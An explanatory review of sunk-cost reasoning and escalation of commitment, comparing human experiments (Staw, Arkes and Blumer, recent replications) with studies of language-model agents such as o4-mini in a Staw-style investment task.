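# Escalation of Commitment and Sunk-Cost Reasoning in Language-Model Agents

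## What sunk costs and escalation of commitment are, and how they are tested

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue or increase investment in a chosen course of action after evidence that it is failing. Organisational researchers have studied it in people since the 1970s, with cases including the Sydney Opera House, the Shoreham nuclear power plant and Denver International Airport. Language models now make or advise on similar decisions, and Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran what they believed was the first test of whether models escalate too. They had reason to expect it because models learn from text that people wrote and may pick up people's habits of judgement from it. The opposite is equally plausible, because that text also includes many economics textbooks that warn against this mistake. A model's tendency to escalate may also depend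 on whether it made the original decision, inherited it, is advising the person who made it, or is deciding jointly with another model.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give the example of two friends with tickets to a football game. One won his ticket in a radio contest, and the other paid 12 dollars. On the day of the game, there is a blizzard. The contest winner decides to stay at home, but his friend wants to go so as not to waste the 12 dollars, although he cannot recover the money either way. The sunk-cost effect is this greater tendency to continue because of past spending, when future costs and prospects are the same.

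The sunk-cost effect requires only past spending. Arkes and Blumer asked college students to imagine they had bought nonrefundable tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend, a 100-dollar trip to Michigan and a 50-dollar trip to Wisconsin, and expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. Neither trip was failing, whereas escalation of commitment involves deciding whether to put more into a chosen course of action after bad news about it. Most later work copies Barry Staw's 1976 experiment with business students, which tested such a decision. Sunk costs may drive escalation, but so may the wish to justify one's earlier choice. Researchers therefore vary personal responsibility by comparing decision-makers who made the original choice with those who face an inherited decision, one made by a predecessor. Choice-supportive bias, a related tendency to favour an option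 because one has already chosen it, can occur with no money spent and no bad news.

### The forward-looking rule

The standard economic rule is to continue only if the expected future benefit exceeds the future cost. Suppose a project has consumed 8 million dollars, needs 2 million more, and then has a 30% chance of returning 5 million and a 70% chance of returning nothing. The expected return is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 million, so continuing is worth 0.5 million less than stopping. The 8 million doesn't affect this difference because it is spent either way. A company that stops now ends up 8 million down, and one that continues ends up 8.5 million down on average. Stopping would still be better by half a million if the company had already spent 80 million, or nothing. With the same remaining cost and payoff, continuing would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 40%.

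*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) adds a single term to this rule. Its agent treats quitting as if it carried a penalty of λ × C, where C is everything spent so far and λ (lambda), which is zero or greater, measures the strength of the bias. The agent continues if the expected payoff from continuing is at least −λC. In the example C is 8 million, so the agent continues if 8λ is at least 0.5, which means λ is at least 0.0625. Even this weak bias, which counts each dollar spent as a little over six cents' worth of reason to continue, makes the agent finish a project it should drop, because it has already spent so much.

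Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a slot machine that pays 10 dollars with probability 1/3. A promotion cuts the price of the first round to 3 dollars, and the second costs the usual 4. An unbiased player takes the first round, which is worth 1/3 of a dollar on average, and leaves after a loss because the second is worth −2/3. A player with λ = 1/3 who has lost 3 dollars treats leaving as a loss of 1, which is worse than −2/3, and so plays again. That player's expectation over both rounds is −1/9 of a dollar. Kleinberg and colleagues call this player naive because it plans as if it will be unbiased later. A sophisticated player foresees playing the second round and refuses to start, so it misses the favorable first bet. In longer problems, each step adds to C, which raises the penalty for quitting at the next step, and a naive player's expected loss can grow exponentially with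 the size of the problem.

The model has no variable for who spent the money. In the model, an agent that inherits a sunk cost of 8 million behaves the same as one that ran it up, so any effect of role would have to appear as a different λ for different roles. The model also leaves out a second way past spending can affect the decision, which is by raising the forecast chance of success. Arkes and Blumer asked students to rate a failing aircraft project's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Those whose imagined company had already invested gave it 41 on average, and those whose company had not gave it 34. In the worked example, a seven-point rise would lift the chance of success from 30% to 37% and shrink the expected loss to 0.15 million, and a λ of less than 0.02 would then be enough to keep the project going. An experimenter cannot tell from a decision to continue alone whether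 a penalty for quitting or an inflated forecast produced it.

### When persisting is reasonable

In practice, persisting is often rational because of future costs or benefits that the simple example leaves out. If cancelling the project triggered a fee of 0.6 million, stopping would be worth −0.6 million against −0.5 million for continuing, so the company should finish. Keeping a project alive can also preserve an option. O'Brien and Folta (2009) argue that a firm should not automatically leave an industry once the expected value of staying falls below zero, since a firm that stays can still profit if conditions improve. In the worked example, suppose that a trial costing 0.2 million would reveal whether the project will succeed. Running the trial, and paying the 2 million only if the result is good, is worth 0.3 × (5 − 2) − 0.2 = 0.7 million, whereas committing the 2 million now is worth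 −0.5 million.

Past spending can also be informative. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may have good reason to keep waiting rather than call a taxi, because further waiting makes the bus more likely to come. Arkes and Blumer accept this argument, which they take from Northcraft and Wolf, and exclude such cases from their pure demonstrations. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely apply the idea to memory. If an investor has forgotten the original forecast, a large past investment suggests that the forecast was good. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) adds reputation and limits on money and time as reasons to continue. A manager who abandons projects may look like a poor judge of them, and a firm that has spent most of its budget may be unable to afford the alternative.

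Some writers conclude that the "fallacy" is largely a misdiagnosis. In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, Gwern Branwen argues that the convincing examples mostly concern organisations, and that causes such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does. Philosophers have gone further and argued that past investments can themselves be a good reason to continue. According to Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), Thomas Kelly argues that a present action can redeem earlier ones, since a person may reasonably want other people's sacrifices not to have been in vain. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody notes that people feel pressure to use what they have paid for only in some cases. A person who buys an opera ticket feels pressure to use it, but nobody feels pressure to burn down a house to get some use out of the fire insurance.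 He argues that carrying on sometimes lets people tell a flattering and plausible story in which their earlier choice was no mistake, and that they can reasonably care about that story because they are social and need others to see them as good teammates.

Doody himself raises the obvious objection that this argument is a bait-and-switch. Poking oneself in the eye would be rational for a very large sum of money, but that does not make it sensible in general. On this view, a decision can still affect reputation, information and whether the dead are honoured, so the rule to ignore sunk costs survives once these are counted among the decision's future consequences. The objection seems right about the rule, but the critics still have a substantial point, because an observer who does not know which consequences the agent is weighing cannot call a particular act of persistence a mistake.

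There is also some evidence of a sunk-cost effect when people have almost no other reason to favor the more expensive option. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had heated two identical TV dinners, one bought for 3 dollars and the other for 5, when their guest cancelled. They could not save the spare and had to choose which to eat. The price was no guide to quality, and no one was watching. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the 5-dollar dinner and 2 chose the 3-dollar one. About three quarters of the students therefore did not show the effect, and all of them were answering a questionnaire with nothing at stake.

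Whether these excuses apply to a language model depends heavily on the prompt. A model answering a one-off test question has no career to protect unless the prompt describes one. A prompt that makes the model's job depend on the result gives it a reason to care how it looks to others.

### What a valid test needs

Doody defines honouring sunk costs as choosing to carry on when, with all else fixed, the same person would have chosen otherwise had the cost not been sunk. Experimenters cannot observe one decision under both histories, so they usually give one group a scenario with the sunk cost and another group a version without it. The prospects are identical in both versions, but holding everything else fixed is difficult.

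In Arkes and Blumer's best-known pair of scenarios, one group imagined running an airline company that had put 10 million dollars into a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival brought out a faster and more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the funds to finish. Another group could spend their last 1 million of research money on starting such a plane from nothing, against the same rival, and only 10 of 60 said yes. But the groups differed in more than past spending, since a plane that costs 1 million in total may simply be a bad plane. To address this, Arkes and Blumer reran the second version with 10 million in place of 1 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. This change makes the planes comparable, but it also makes the remaining cost ten times higher than in the first group, so neither version matches everything. Since the result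 was the same both times, the mismatch probably mattered little. A cleaner version would give the second group a plane that is already 90% built and cost them nothing.

Experiments that vary the decision-maker's role can mislead in a similar way. When Arkes and Blumer retold the story about an "Acme Airline Company" instead of "you", the share willing to finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%, which looks like a weaker sunk-cost effect. But the share willing to start one with no money already spent also fell, from 17% to 5%. The sunk-cost effect is the gap between these two shares, and it shrank only from 69 to 58 percentage points. If an experiment varies role without also varying past spending or the news about the project, researchers can mistake a general reluctance to spend for resistance to sunk costs.

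A test must also be able to detect errors in either direction. Kleinberg and colleagues' penalty can be used to calculate how strong a bias must be to change the decision in a given scenario. If the project in the worked example had a 10% chance of success, continuing would be worth −1.5 million, and only an agent with λ above about 0.19 would go on. At a 39% chance, the expected loss would be 0.05 million, and a λ just above 0.006 would be enough. Hopeless projects therefore reveal only severe bias, and a model that stops every time may still be moderately biased. The test also needs projects worth continuing. At a 50% chance of success, continuing would be worth 0.5 million, and an agent that quit because it had already spent 8 million would be making the opposite error, equivalent to a negative λ. A model trained on warnings about sunk costs could plausibly do this, and it would score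 as perfectly rational on a test made up only of bad projects.

### Language models and the four roles

A language model produces text in response to its context, which is all the text available to it in a given run, including standing instructions from whoever set it up, messages from a user, and its own earlier output. A language-model agent takes a series of actions towards a goal. The model writes a request, such as a search query. A surrounding program executes the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. In most of these experiments, a model's "past investment" is therefore only text in its context, which an experimenter can write.

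The simplest way to put a model in a decision-making position is with a role prompt. Barkett and colleagues adapted Staw's investment task into prompts for four positions. The original chooser is a financial executive who awards $10 million for research and development to one of two divisions, is told that five years have passed, and then divides another $20 million between the two. The inheritor is a newly hired executive who divides the $20 million after a predecessor invested the first $10 million. The adviser is a consultant working on behalf of a principal, a vice-president who made the first investment alone and now asks for an opinion on a plan for the next one. The joint deciders are two models, described as peers, that exchange three rounds of messages before making a final decision.

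Comparisons between these positions need care. An original chooser picks the division it judges better, while a random draw picks the predecessor's division. A chooser that keeps favoring its division may therefore be following its first assessment of the evidence rather than defending a decision. Advisers support or oppose a plan, and their answers can't be converted into dollars. An adviser that backs a failing project may also only be agreeing with its principal.

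The other tool is a prefilled history, a fabricated record of earlier steps placed in the context before the model starts to act. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) uses it with agents that answer questions by using one tool to search a small collection of invented documents and another to open them. The agent's context begins with up to ten fabricated searches that lead to a dead end, each followed by the result the real search tool would have returned. These steps do not count against the agent's allowance of 12 live tool calls, so it has the same number of calls left with or without them. Because a long record might change behaviour through its length alone, Xiao and Yu also built a neutral record with the same number of steps and within 5% of the same length, using documents unrelated to either the answer or the dead end.

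They also vary provenance, meaning whether earlier work is described as the model's own or as someone else's. For this comparison, they replace the fabricated steps with a written summary, which one version introduces as the work "you have done so far" and the other as the notes of "a previous assistant". Because the listed steps are identical, this separates authorship from content more cleanly than a role prompt can. A limitation is that the model never did the work. The substitute is reasonable in that genuine earlier steps would also reach the model as text in its context, but a fabricated record may contain searches that this model would never have made.

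## How people behave: choosing, inheriting and advising on a failing investment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students each play a financial executive at a company with falling earnings. The company could put $10 million of extra development money into only one of its two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some students chose the division themselves, and others read that another financial officer had already chosen it. All of them then saw how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two in any proportion. Staw measured commitment as the share of the $20 million that went to the division chosen the first time.

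The students had no influence on the results. In one set of figures, Consumer returned to profit while Industrial kept declining. The other set had the same numbers with the labels swapped, so a student who picked Consumer and then received that set had backed a failure. The design has four groups because either the student or a predecessor made the first choice, and it turned out either well or badly.

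Staw found the highest commitment among students whose own choice had failed. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, put his effects at d = 0.49 for personal responsibility and d = 0.55 for results, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation in their own data is a little under $5 million, so an effect of 0.49 would be about $2.4 million of the $20 million. The effect of results is more surprising, because one would expect people to move money towards a division that is recovering, but Staw's students gave more to the one that was getting worse.

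### Repeating the experiment

Dhanda and colleagues ran Staw's experiment again with his materials and 400 online participants. These are the average amounts, in millions of dollars, that people gave to the division chosen first:

| | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Participant made the first choice | 11.49 | 8.41 |
| Predecessor made the first choice | 9.02 | 6.99 |

Participants who had chosen a division gave it more money than those who had inherited the choice, as in Staw's 1976 study. Unlike in that study, participants gave less to a division that had failed, and even those who had chosen it gave it less than half of the money. Dhanda and colleagues call these results partial support for Staw.

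The support is weaker than it looks. If people escalate to defend a decision that went wrong, the gap between choosers and inheritors should be clearly larger after failure than after success, since a person whose choice succeeded has nothing to defend. But the gap is 1.42 million after failure, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and 2.47 million after success. With 400 people spread over four groups, the difference between these two gaps could easily be chance.

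A simpler explanation is that the choosers stuck to their first opinion of the two divisions. They would then give more money to the division they had chosen whether it had done well or badly, which matches the table. It would be fairer to ask inheritors which division they would have picked, and to compare choosers only with the inheritors who agreed with their predecessor.

The gap after failure also came almost entirely from one division. When Industrial was the failing choice, choosers gave it 8.73 million and inheritors gave it 6.35 million. When Consumer was the failing choice, choosers gave it 7.75 million and inheritors 7.63 million. These groups are small and the difference between divisions may be noise, but if people had a general need to justify their decisions, the gap should have appeared in both.

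In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) found no effect of responsibility. They translated Staw's materials into Polish and analysed 365 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.26. Choosers and inheritors divided the money in much the same way (p = 0.83), and there was no sign that responsibility mattered more after failure (p = 0.70). Participants gave somewhat more to successful divisions. Białek and colleagues describe this as consistent with Staw, although he had found the opposite. They also tested whether people who are better with numbers, or more inclined to check an intuitive answer, escalate less, but neither trait predicted how participants divided the money.

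In Staw's experiment, students who made the first choice also wrote a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out of their version because writing about a choice improves memory for the information behind it, which is a separate effect. Leaving it out is defensible, but justifying a choice in writing may also be part of what commits people to it. They used no attention checks, and instead excluded anyone who finished in under 200 seconds or took more than 3,000.

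Much earlier, Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated only the condition in which participants had made the failing choice themselves and found no escalation. Some personality types cut the failing division's funds, and others gave the two divisions similar amounts. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish study as a failed replication and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. In another part of their project, Dhanda and colleagues could not replicate Wong and Kwong's 2007 finding that responsibility and possible regret both increase escalation.

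These failures contrast with reviews of the literature, which report escalation in business, politics, gambling and personal life. A meta-analysis can only average the studies it finds, and studies that find an effect are easier to publish, so large preregistered replications are better evidence about the size of the effect. These replications suggest that making the first choice raises later investment by between zero and about 0.4 standard deviations, and that most people today respond to bad results by moving money elsewhere.

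Staw's task also includes only one decision after the bad news. In *Continuing Investment Under Conditions of Failure*, McCain (1986) argues that escalation occurs early in a failing investment and that people may typically cut back later. If he is right, a single allocation measures people when they are most likely to escalate, and would overstate how long they persist when they decide repeatedly.

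### Why people might persist

Staw explains escalation as self-justification. People like to think of themselves as competent, and a failed decision threatens that view. Investing more gives them a chance to prove the decision was right. Brockner (1992), in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that people's unwillingness to admit that earlier spending was in vain explains at least part of escalation. On this account, people escalate only if they made the decision themselves and saw it fail. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested that requirement with 257 undergraduates. Responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but people also escalated without them, so self-justification cannot be the only cause.

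A rival explanation is loss framing. People often take bigger risks to escape a loss than to make a gain. Suppose a company has spent 8 million dollars on a project that needs 2 million more and then has a 15% chance of returning 10 million. The expected return is 1.5 million, so continuing costs half a million on average. Suppose also that the pain of a loss grows with the square root of its size, so that each further million hurts less than the one before. Stopping means a certain loss of 8 million, with a pain of √8 ≈ 2.83. Continuing means an 85% chance of losing 10 million and a 15% chance of breaking even, with an average pain of 0.85 × √10 ≈ 2.69. Continuing is less painful on average, so the company continues despite the expected cost.

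Loss framing can make choosers and inheritors behave differently without any need for self-justification. A new executive may not count the predecessor's 8 million as a personal loss. Stopping then leaves the executive at zero, while continuing offers a 15% chance of gaining 8 million and an 85% chance of losing 2 million. If pleasure from gains follows the same square-root rule, continuing is worth 0.15 × √8 − 0.85 × √2 ≈ −0.78, so the executive stops. A gap between choosers and inheritors after failure therefore does not by itself show that the choosers were protecting their self-image.

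People may also continue because they are close to finishing. In Arkes and Blumer's aircraft scenario, some students read about a company that had already spent money on a plane, and others about a company that would start from nothing. The first company was also much closer to having a plane. In studies like this, money spent and work completed increase together, and some later research that separated the two has cast doubt on how robust the sunk-cost effect is. Nearness to completion can't explain Staw's result, because funding a division's development has no point of completion.

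People may also persist because they dislike waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of a 1996 study by Arkes, reproduced two of his three demonstrations that people make worse choices to avoid wasting something. In one of the two reproduced scenarios, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice. This motive should not depend much on a person's role, since abandoning a half-built plane wastes just as much whoever ordered it.

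Finally, people may persist because others reward them for it. In three experiments with 3,888 participants, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (*Staying the Course*) found that observers saw people who escalated as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. The person who made the original decision has the most to gain from persisting, because a successor can change course without breaking a promise.

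Field data can't easily separate these motives, but they suggest that escalation occurs outside questionnaires. In *The econometrics and behavioral economics of escalation of commitment*, Camerer and Weber (1999) re-examined Staw and Hoang's well-known study of professional basketball teams. They expected that reasonable motives might explain the apparent escalation and tested several, but some evidence of escalation remained.

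The evidence from experiments with real choices is less consistent. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios, but the same people quit more readily after spending more in a task where they actually made the investments. Someone who compares a language model's responses to written scenarios with "human behaviour" may therefore be comparing them with people's questionnaire answers rather than their actual choices.

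### Sunk effort

An agent that has run ten searches has spent effort, so the nearest human comparison is with people who have already worked on something. Until recently, the evidence about how past effort affects people's decisions was poor. *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people stuck with a product more often if choosing it had taken more mental work, and a series of direct replications that failed to find the effect. It suggests that the earlier study looked at the wrong kind of decision, because participants chose between two finished options and got something either way. A person who abandons an unfinished project gets nothing for the work already done, which may make past effort harder to ignore.

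In their task, participants saw a "project" with a 40, 50 or 60% chance of success and had five seconds to decide whether to work on it. Working meant solving a mental arithmetic problem, such as 9 + 2 − 8 − 1 or the harder 5 + 7 − 4 + 3. Some projects then ended. Others needed a second problem, with a new difficulty and a new chance of success, and participants could solve it or abandon the project. Participants knew that success depended only on the displayed chance, not on whether their answers were correct. They expected a dollar for each successful project among five drawn at random.

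The first experiment had 36 participants and the second, run online, had 89. In both, people were much more willing to work on a project that they had already worked on. The regression results imply that a typical participant in the first experiment, facing a 50% chance of success, would accept the problem about 75% of the time with no earlier effort and 93% of the time after it. In the second experiment the figures were about 62% and 93%. The amount of earlier effort mattered only when the next problem was hard. People were then more likely to continue if the first problem had also been hard.

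The large jump may not be a sunk-cost effect, though, because the two decisions differed in how much work was left. Participants deciding whether to start a project knew they might have to solve a second problem, as two of the three kinds of trial required. Those who had solved the first problem needed to solve only one more. Someone who ignored the past would still have more reason to continue than to start, since less work remained for the same dollar.

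The comparison between hard and easy first problems avoids this difficulty but has another. When the first problem was hard, only people who agreed to solve it could go on to the second stage. Participants who dislike hard problems would often have dropped out by then, and those who remained would be more willing to solve another hard one whatever they had already done. Bogdanov and colleagues raise other possible explanations, including practice, confidence, and time spent rather than effort. A better test would require everyone to do the first problem and tell them exactly how much work remained.

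This experiment also contains no failure. A project that needs a second problem has not gone badly, so any effect is a sunk-cost effect, not escalation of commitment. The experiment therefore can't show what people do when their effort has led to a dead end, which is the situation Xiao and Yu create for an agent with fabricated searches.

### Inheriting someone else's investment

If self-justification drives escalation, an organisation can prevent it by giving the second decision to someone new. This has been standard advice for decades. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested it in a working organisation and found what they called conditional support.

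*The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) found, across eight experiments with 6,076 participants in total, that people also show sunk-cost effects when someone else has borne the cost. In one scenario, as Białek and colleagues describe it, people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into baking it. The effect did not depend on how close the two people were, or on whether the other person would see that their investment had been honoured. Politeness to a watching friend therefore seems an unlikely explanation, but a dislike of waste fits these results well.

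Olivola's result shows that Staw's design lacked a needed comparison. The students who inherited a decision also inherited 10 million dollars of past spending, and no group made the second allocation without an earlier investment. Suppose that past spending adds one million dollars to what people give the failing division, whoever spent it. Choosers and inheritors would then give equal amounts, and the experiment would show no effect even though both groups were biased. Białek and colleagues considered this explanation for their own result and rejected it because participants gave more to the successful division. That doesn't rule it out, because people could favour the successful division overall and still give the failing one more than they would have without the earlier investment.

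Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, asked what happens when someone who inherits a failing investment feels connected to the person who made it. One of their examples is Lyndon Johnson, who inherited a commitment of 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, a fellow Democrat, and had 537,000 there near the end of his presidency. Many other pressures contributed to that war, so they tested the effect of feeling connected in three small experiments.

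The first experiment used Staw's scenario with smaller sums. The 55 students read that "BG", a previous participant, had invested 5 million dollars in the Consumer division, which had since done worse than the Industrial division. The researchers told some students to imagine BG's thoughts and feelings as he decided, and told the others to stay objective. Every student then divided 10 million dollars between the two divisions. Those who took BG's perspective gave Consumer 5.29 million on average, compared with 3.87 million in the objective group (p = 0.04).

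In the second experiment, the failing investment was an employee instead of a company. The 54 participants wrote about a day in the life of "NS", some while imagining his perspective. They then learned that they now managed Ken, an employee NS had hired, who had run over budget and lost an important contract. Those who had taken NS's perspective gave Ken larger pay rises and more extra holiday than the others did, by about 0.6 standard deviations (p = 0.04).

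In the third experiment, 33 economics students, who had presumably learned in class to ignore sunk costs, wrote about a time when they had worked either with others or alone. The writing task was unrelated to the predecessor, about whom they knew almost nothing. Those who wrote about working with others still gave the predecessor's failing division 5.45 million of the 10 million, while the rest gave it 3.33 million (p = 0.01). Gunia and colleagues also asked participants how they felt about themselves after seeing the results of the first decision. Those who wrote about working with others felt worse, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the effect on investment.

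They take this as evidence that people justify another person's decision as if it were their own, but the support is thin. The group that felt "worse" scored 3.00, the midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale, so on average these students felt neutral about themselves and were hardly under threat. The samples are very small, and two of the three results only just reach the usual threshold for significance. In a much larger study, Olivola found that closeness made no difference to the sunk-cost effect, although he measured the effect of past spending and not the response to failure.

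In Gunia and colleagues' first and third experiments, inheritors with no special connection to their predecessor gave the failing division, on average, 39% and 33% of the money. Dhanda and colleagues' inheritors gave it 35%, a similar share even though the three samples had different sums to divide. The connected inheritors in Gunia and colleagues' two experiments gave 53% and 55%, more than the 42% that Dhanda and colleagues' choosers gave to their own failures. A sentence or two of instructions may matter as much as who made the first decision, but the studies differ in too many ways to conclude that a connected inheritor is worse than a chooser, and none of Gunia and colleagues' experiments included choosers.

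### Giving and taking advice

*The impact of biased information and corresponding meta-information on escalating commitment* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) studied people who decide with the help of experts. In the first experiment, decision-makers escalated further when experts recommended continuing a failing project, and cut back when experts recommended withdrawal. In the second, decision-makers gave the advice less weight after learning that it might be biased. In the third, decision-makers who knew for certain that the experts were trying to manipulate them relied on the advice less, but still could not ignore it entirely.

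A biased adviser can therefore do harm even when the person they advise knows about the bias. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had a practical reason to worry about this, since field data suggest that experts often favour continuing projects, partly because they want to influence the decision. Because these experts have a motive of their own, we can infer little from their behaviour about an adviser who has no stake in the project and simply wants to help.

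The accounts of escalation make different predictions about such an adviser. Self-justification predicts good advice, because the adviser has no earlier decision to defend. Olivola's results suggest that the adviser will still give some weight to the client's past spending. Gunia and colleagues' experiments suggest that the advice depends on how the adviser thinks about the client, and advisers often try to see a problem from the client's side. In Arkes and Blumer's closest test, students judged a version of the aircraft scenario about an "Acme Airline Company", and past spending mattered only somewhat less than when other students imagined running the company themselves. The students who judged Acme were outsiders with no client to please, so this comparison leaves out the pressure to agree that an adviser may feel.

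### What a human-like model would do

Barkett and colleagues gave language models a version of Staw's task, and other researchers have used related ones. Whether a model's answers count as human-like depends heavily on which human results one compares them with. A model that matched Staw's students would give more money to a failing division than to a successful one, and the most to a failing division it had chosen itself. A model that matched the recent replications would move money towards the successful division in every role, giving a failing division around 40% of the money if the model had chosen that division and around 35% if it had inherited it. Compared only with the 1976 results, this second model would seem more rational than people, even though its choices would be similar to those of people in the recent studies.

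The gap between choosing and inheriting should also be small, and perhaps zero. Recent human data show no very large gap. A model that gives the failing division nothing in either role is less attached to it than people are, but its answers reveal little about the effect of role, because an inheritor can't give less than nothing. If a gap does appear, researchers also need to check what happens after success. A model that favours its own division equally after failure and after success is probably keeping to its first opinion.

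A human-like model that inherits a decision would probably still give some weight to its predecessor's spending, and may give the failing division more money if the prompt asks it to take the predecessor's perspective. The human evidence supports only a loose prediction for advisers. A human-like adviser with no stake in the project would probably be influenced by the client's past spending, but somewhat less than a person deciding for themselves. The influence would probably be stronger if the adviser identified with the client.

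## A model as investor and as adviser in the same investment task

Barkett and colleagues ran Staw's investment task on one language model, the 16 April 2025 version of OpenAI's o4-mini. It is a small reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these results describe how one model behaved in 2025.

In Study 1 the model is an investor who either made the first investment or inherited it. In Study 2 it advises a vice-president who made the first investment. Each study has 2,000 trials (single runs of the model through the scenario), with 500 in each of four conditions.

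### The investor's instructions

As the original chooser, the model receives ten years of financial figures for the Consumer Products and Industrial Products divisions and must give the first $10 million to whichever has better prospects for future earnings. After choosing, it is told that senior management is watching its performance closely and that it will keep its job only if its judgement is sound.

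The chosen division does well over the next five years in half of the trials and badly in the other half. Before dividing the next $20 million, the model reads a reminder of which division it picked and another instruction to consider what each division will contribute to future earnings.

The warning that the model could lose its job replaces a step in Staw's experiment, in which students wrote their names on every page of the case materials. The change makes sense because a signature would mean little to a model, but the warning may not have the same effect. Signing a page ties a person to a choice already made, while a threat of dismissal also gives them a reason to get the next choice right. An executive could respond to the threat either by defending the first investment or by quickly abandoning it.

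As the inheritor, the model reads that senior management hired it because they were dissatisfied with the previous research leadership. Its predecessor invested in 1967, and the model divides the next $20 million in 1972. It gets no warning about its job and no feedback on its performance.

The two versions therefore differ in more than who made the first choice. Only the chooser is under scrutiny. The inheritor also learns that management was unhappy with the people who previously ran research, which hints that it should change course. This hint is odd in the half of the trials where the predecessor's division has recovered.

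### Where the investor put the money

These are the average amounts, in millions of dollars out of 20, that the model gave to the division that received the first investment:

| | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model made the first choice | 14.41 | 4.65 |
| Predecessor made the first choice | 14.19 | 5.18 |

Staw's students gave the most money to a division they had chosen themselves and seen fail, whereas the model gave the least in that condition. After failure, the model gave a division it had chosen 0.53 million less than one it had inherited. After success, it gave the chosen division 0.22 million more, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.096). Self-justification predicts that having chosen the division increases funding most after failure. The model's interaction between responsibility and results was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but ran in the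 opposite direction to Staw's.

The results of the first investment account for most of the variation in how the model divided the money, and role accounts for very little. The model invested 9.76 million more after good news than after bad when it had chosen the division, and 9.01 million more when it had inherited it. In Dhanda and colleagues' replication with people, the difference was about 3.1 million for choosers and 2.0 million for inheritors. The model responded in the same direction as these recent participants, but its response was about three times as large as theirs when it had chosen the division and more than four times as large when it had inherited it.

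The model differed from people more in how it responded to having made the choice. Averaged over success and failure, people in Dhanda and colleagues' study who had chosen their division gave it 1.9 million more than people who had inherited theirs. The model gave a division it had chosen 0.16 million less than one it had inherited. A wish to justify the choice, or loyalty to a first opinion, may explain why people favour a division they picked, but the model showed no such preference in this task.

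The effect of the model's role is small in dollars, which effect sizes in standard deviations can obscure. After failure, the gap between the model's two roles is 0.54 standard deviations. Dhanda and colleagues calculated a similar effect of personal responsibility in Staw's original data, 0.49, but in the opposite direction. The model's answers varied much less than people's, though, with a standard deviation after failure of about $1 million, compared with a little under $5 million for the people in the replication. Half a standard deviation is therefore about half a million dollars for the model and more than two million for people.

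The warning about the model's job is one plausible cause of its reversal. Choosers gave a recovering division slightly more than inheritors did and a failing division slightly less, so their answers followed the results more closely. The warning could produce this pattern by making the model pay more attention to the figures, even if the model had no attitude towards its own earlier choice. Researchers could test this by giving the inheritor the same warning or by removing it from both versions.

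Differences between the divisions may also matter, since only the inheritor's is picked at random. The model did not simply stick to its first opinion, since that would have raised its investment in a failing division it had chosen. But the published averages could arise even if role had no effect. Suppose the model would give 4.65 million to a failing Consumer division and 5.71 million to a failing Industrial one, whoever made the first choice. If it always chose Consumer at the start, choosers would average 4.65 million. Inheritors would face each division half of the time and average 5.18 million, and these two averages match the published ones. Barkett and colleagues do not report how often the model chose each division. In Dhanda and colleagues' data, the gap after failure came almost entirely from Industrial, so averaging over the divisions can hide large differences between them.

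The large number of trials doesn't remove these problems. Barkett and colleagues call the trials "participants", but 500 trials of one condition are repeated answers from the same model to nearly the same text. Repetition gives a precise average for that text but doesn't show how much the average would change if the prompt were reworded. Rewording could easily shift it by half a million dollars. The large effect of good and bad results is much more likely to persist after rewording than the small effect of role.

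### Whether the investor was rational

Barkett and colleagues attribute "strong rational cost-benefit logic" to the model and describe its withdrawal from failing divisions as "rational divestment". The model did respond to bad news, but it is harder to judge whether it divided the money well, because the scenario does not specify what a dollar of research would earn in either division.

If each extra dollar earned the same return as the one before, the best decision would be to put all $20 million into the division with the higher return. Giving 4.65 million to the weaker division would be a mistake. If returns diminish, splitting the money can be best. Suppose that x million dollars in the failing division earns a√x, and the remaining 20 − x million in the other division earns b√(20 − x), where a and b measure how productive research is in each. Total earnings are highest when the last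 dollar earns the same in both places, which happens when

(20 − x) / x = (b / a)².

Giving the failing division 4.65 million is then best if research in the other division is about 1.82 times as productive, and giving it 5.18 million is best if the ratio is about 1.69. Nothing in the scenario favours either ratio, so the model's answers in the two roles are equally reasonable. A larger share for the failing division could also be reasonable if research money does the most good where a product line has fallen behind.

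The instructions also come close to stating the forward-looking rule, because they ask the model to divide the money according to expected contributions to future earnings. A model that follows them will disregard the first $10 million, even if it would not have done so unprompted. An agent in the middle of a long task may receive no such instruction. Running the same trials without it would show how much the model's choices depend on it.

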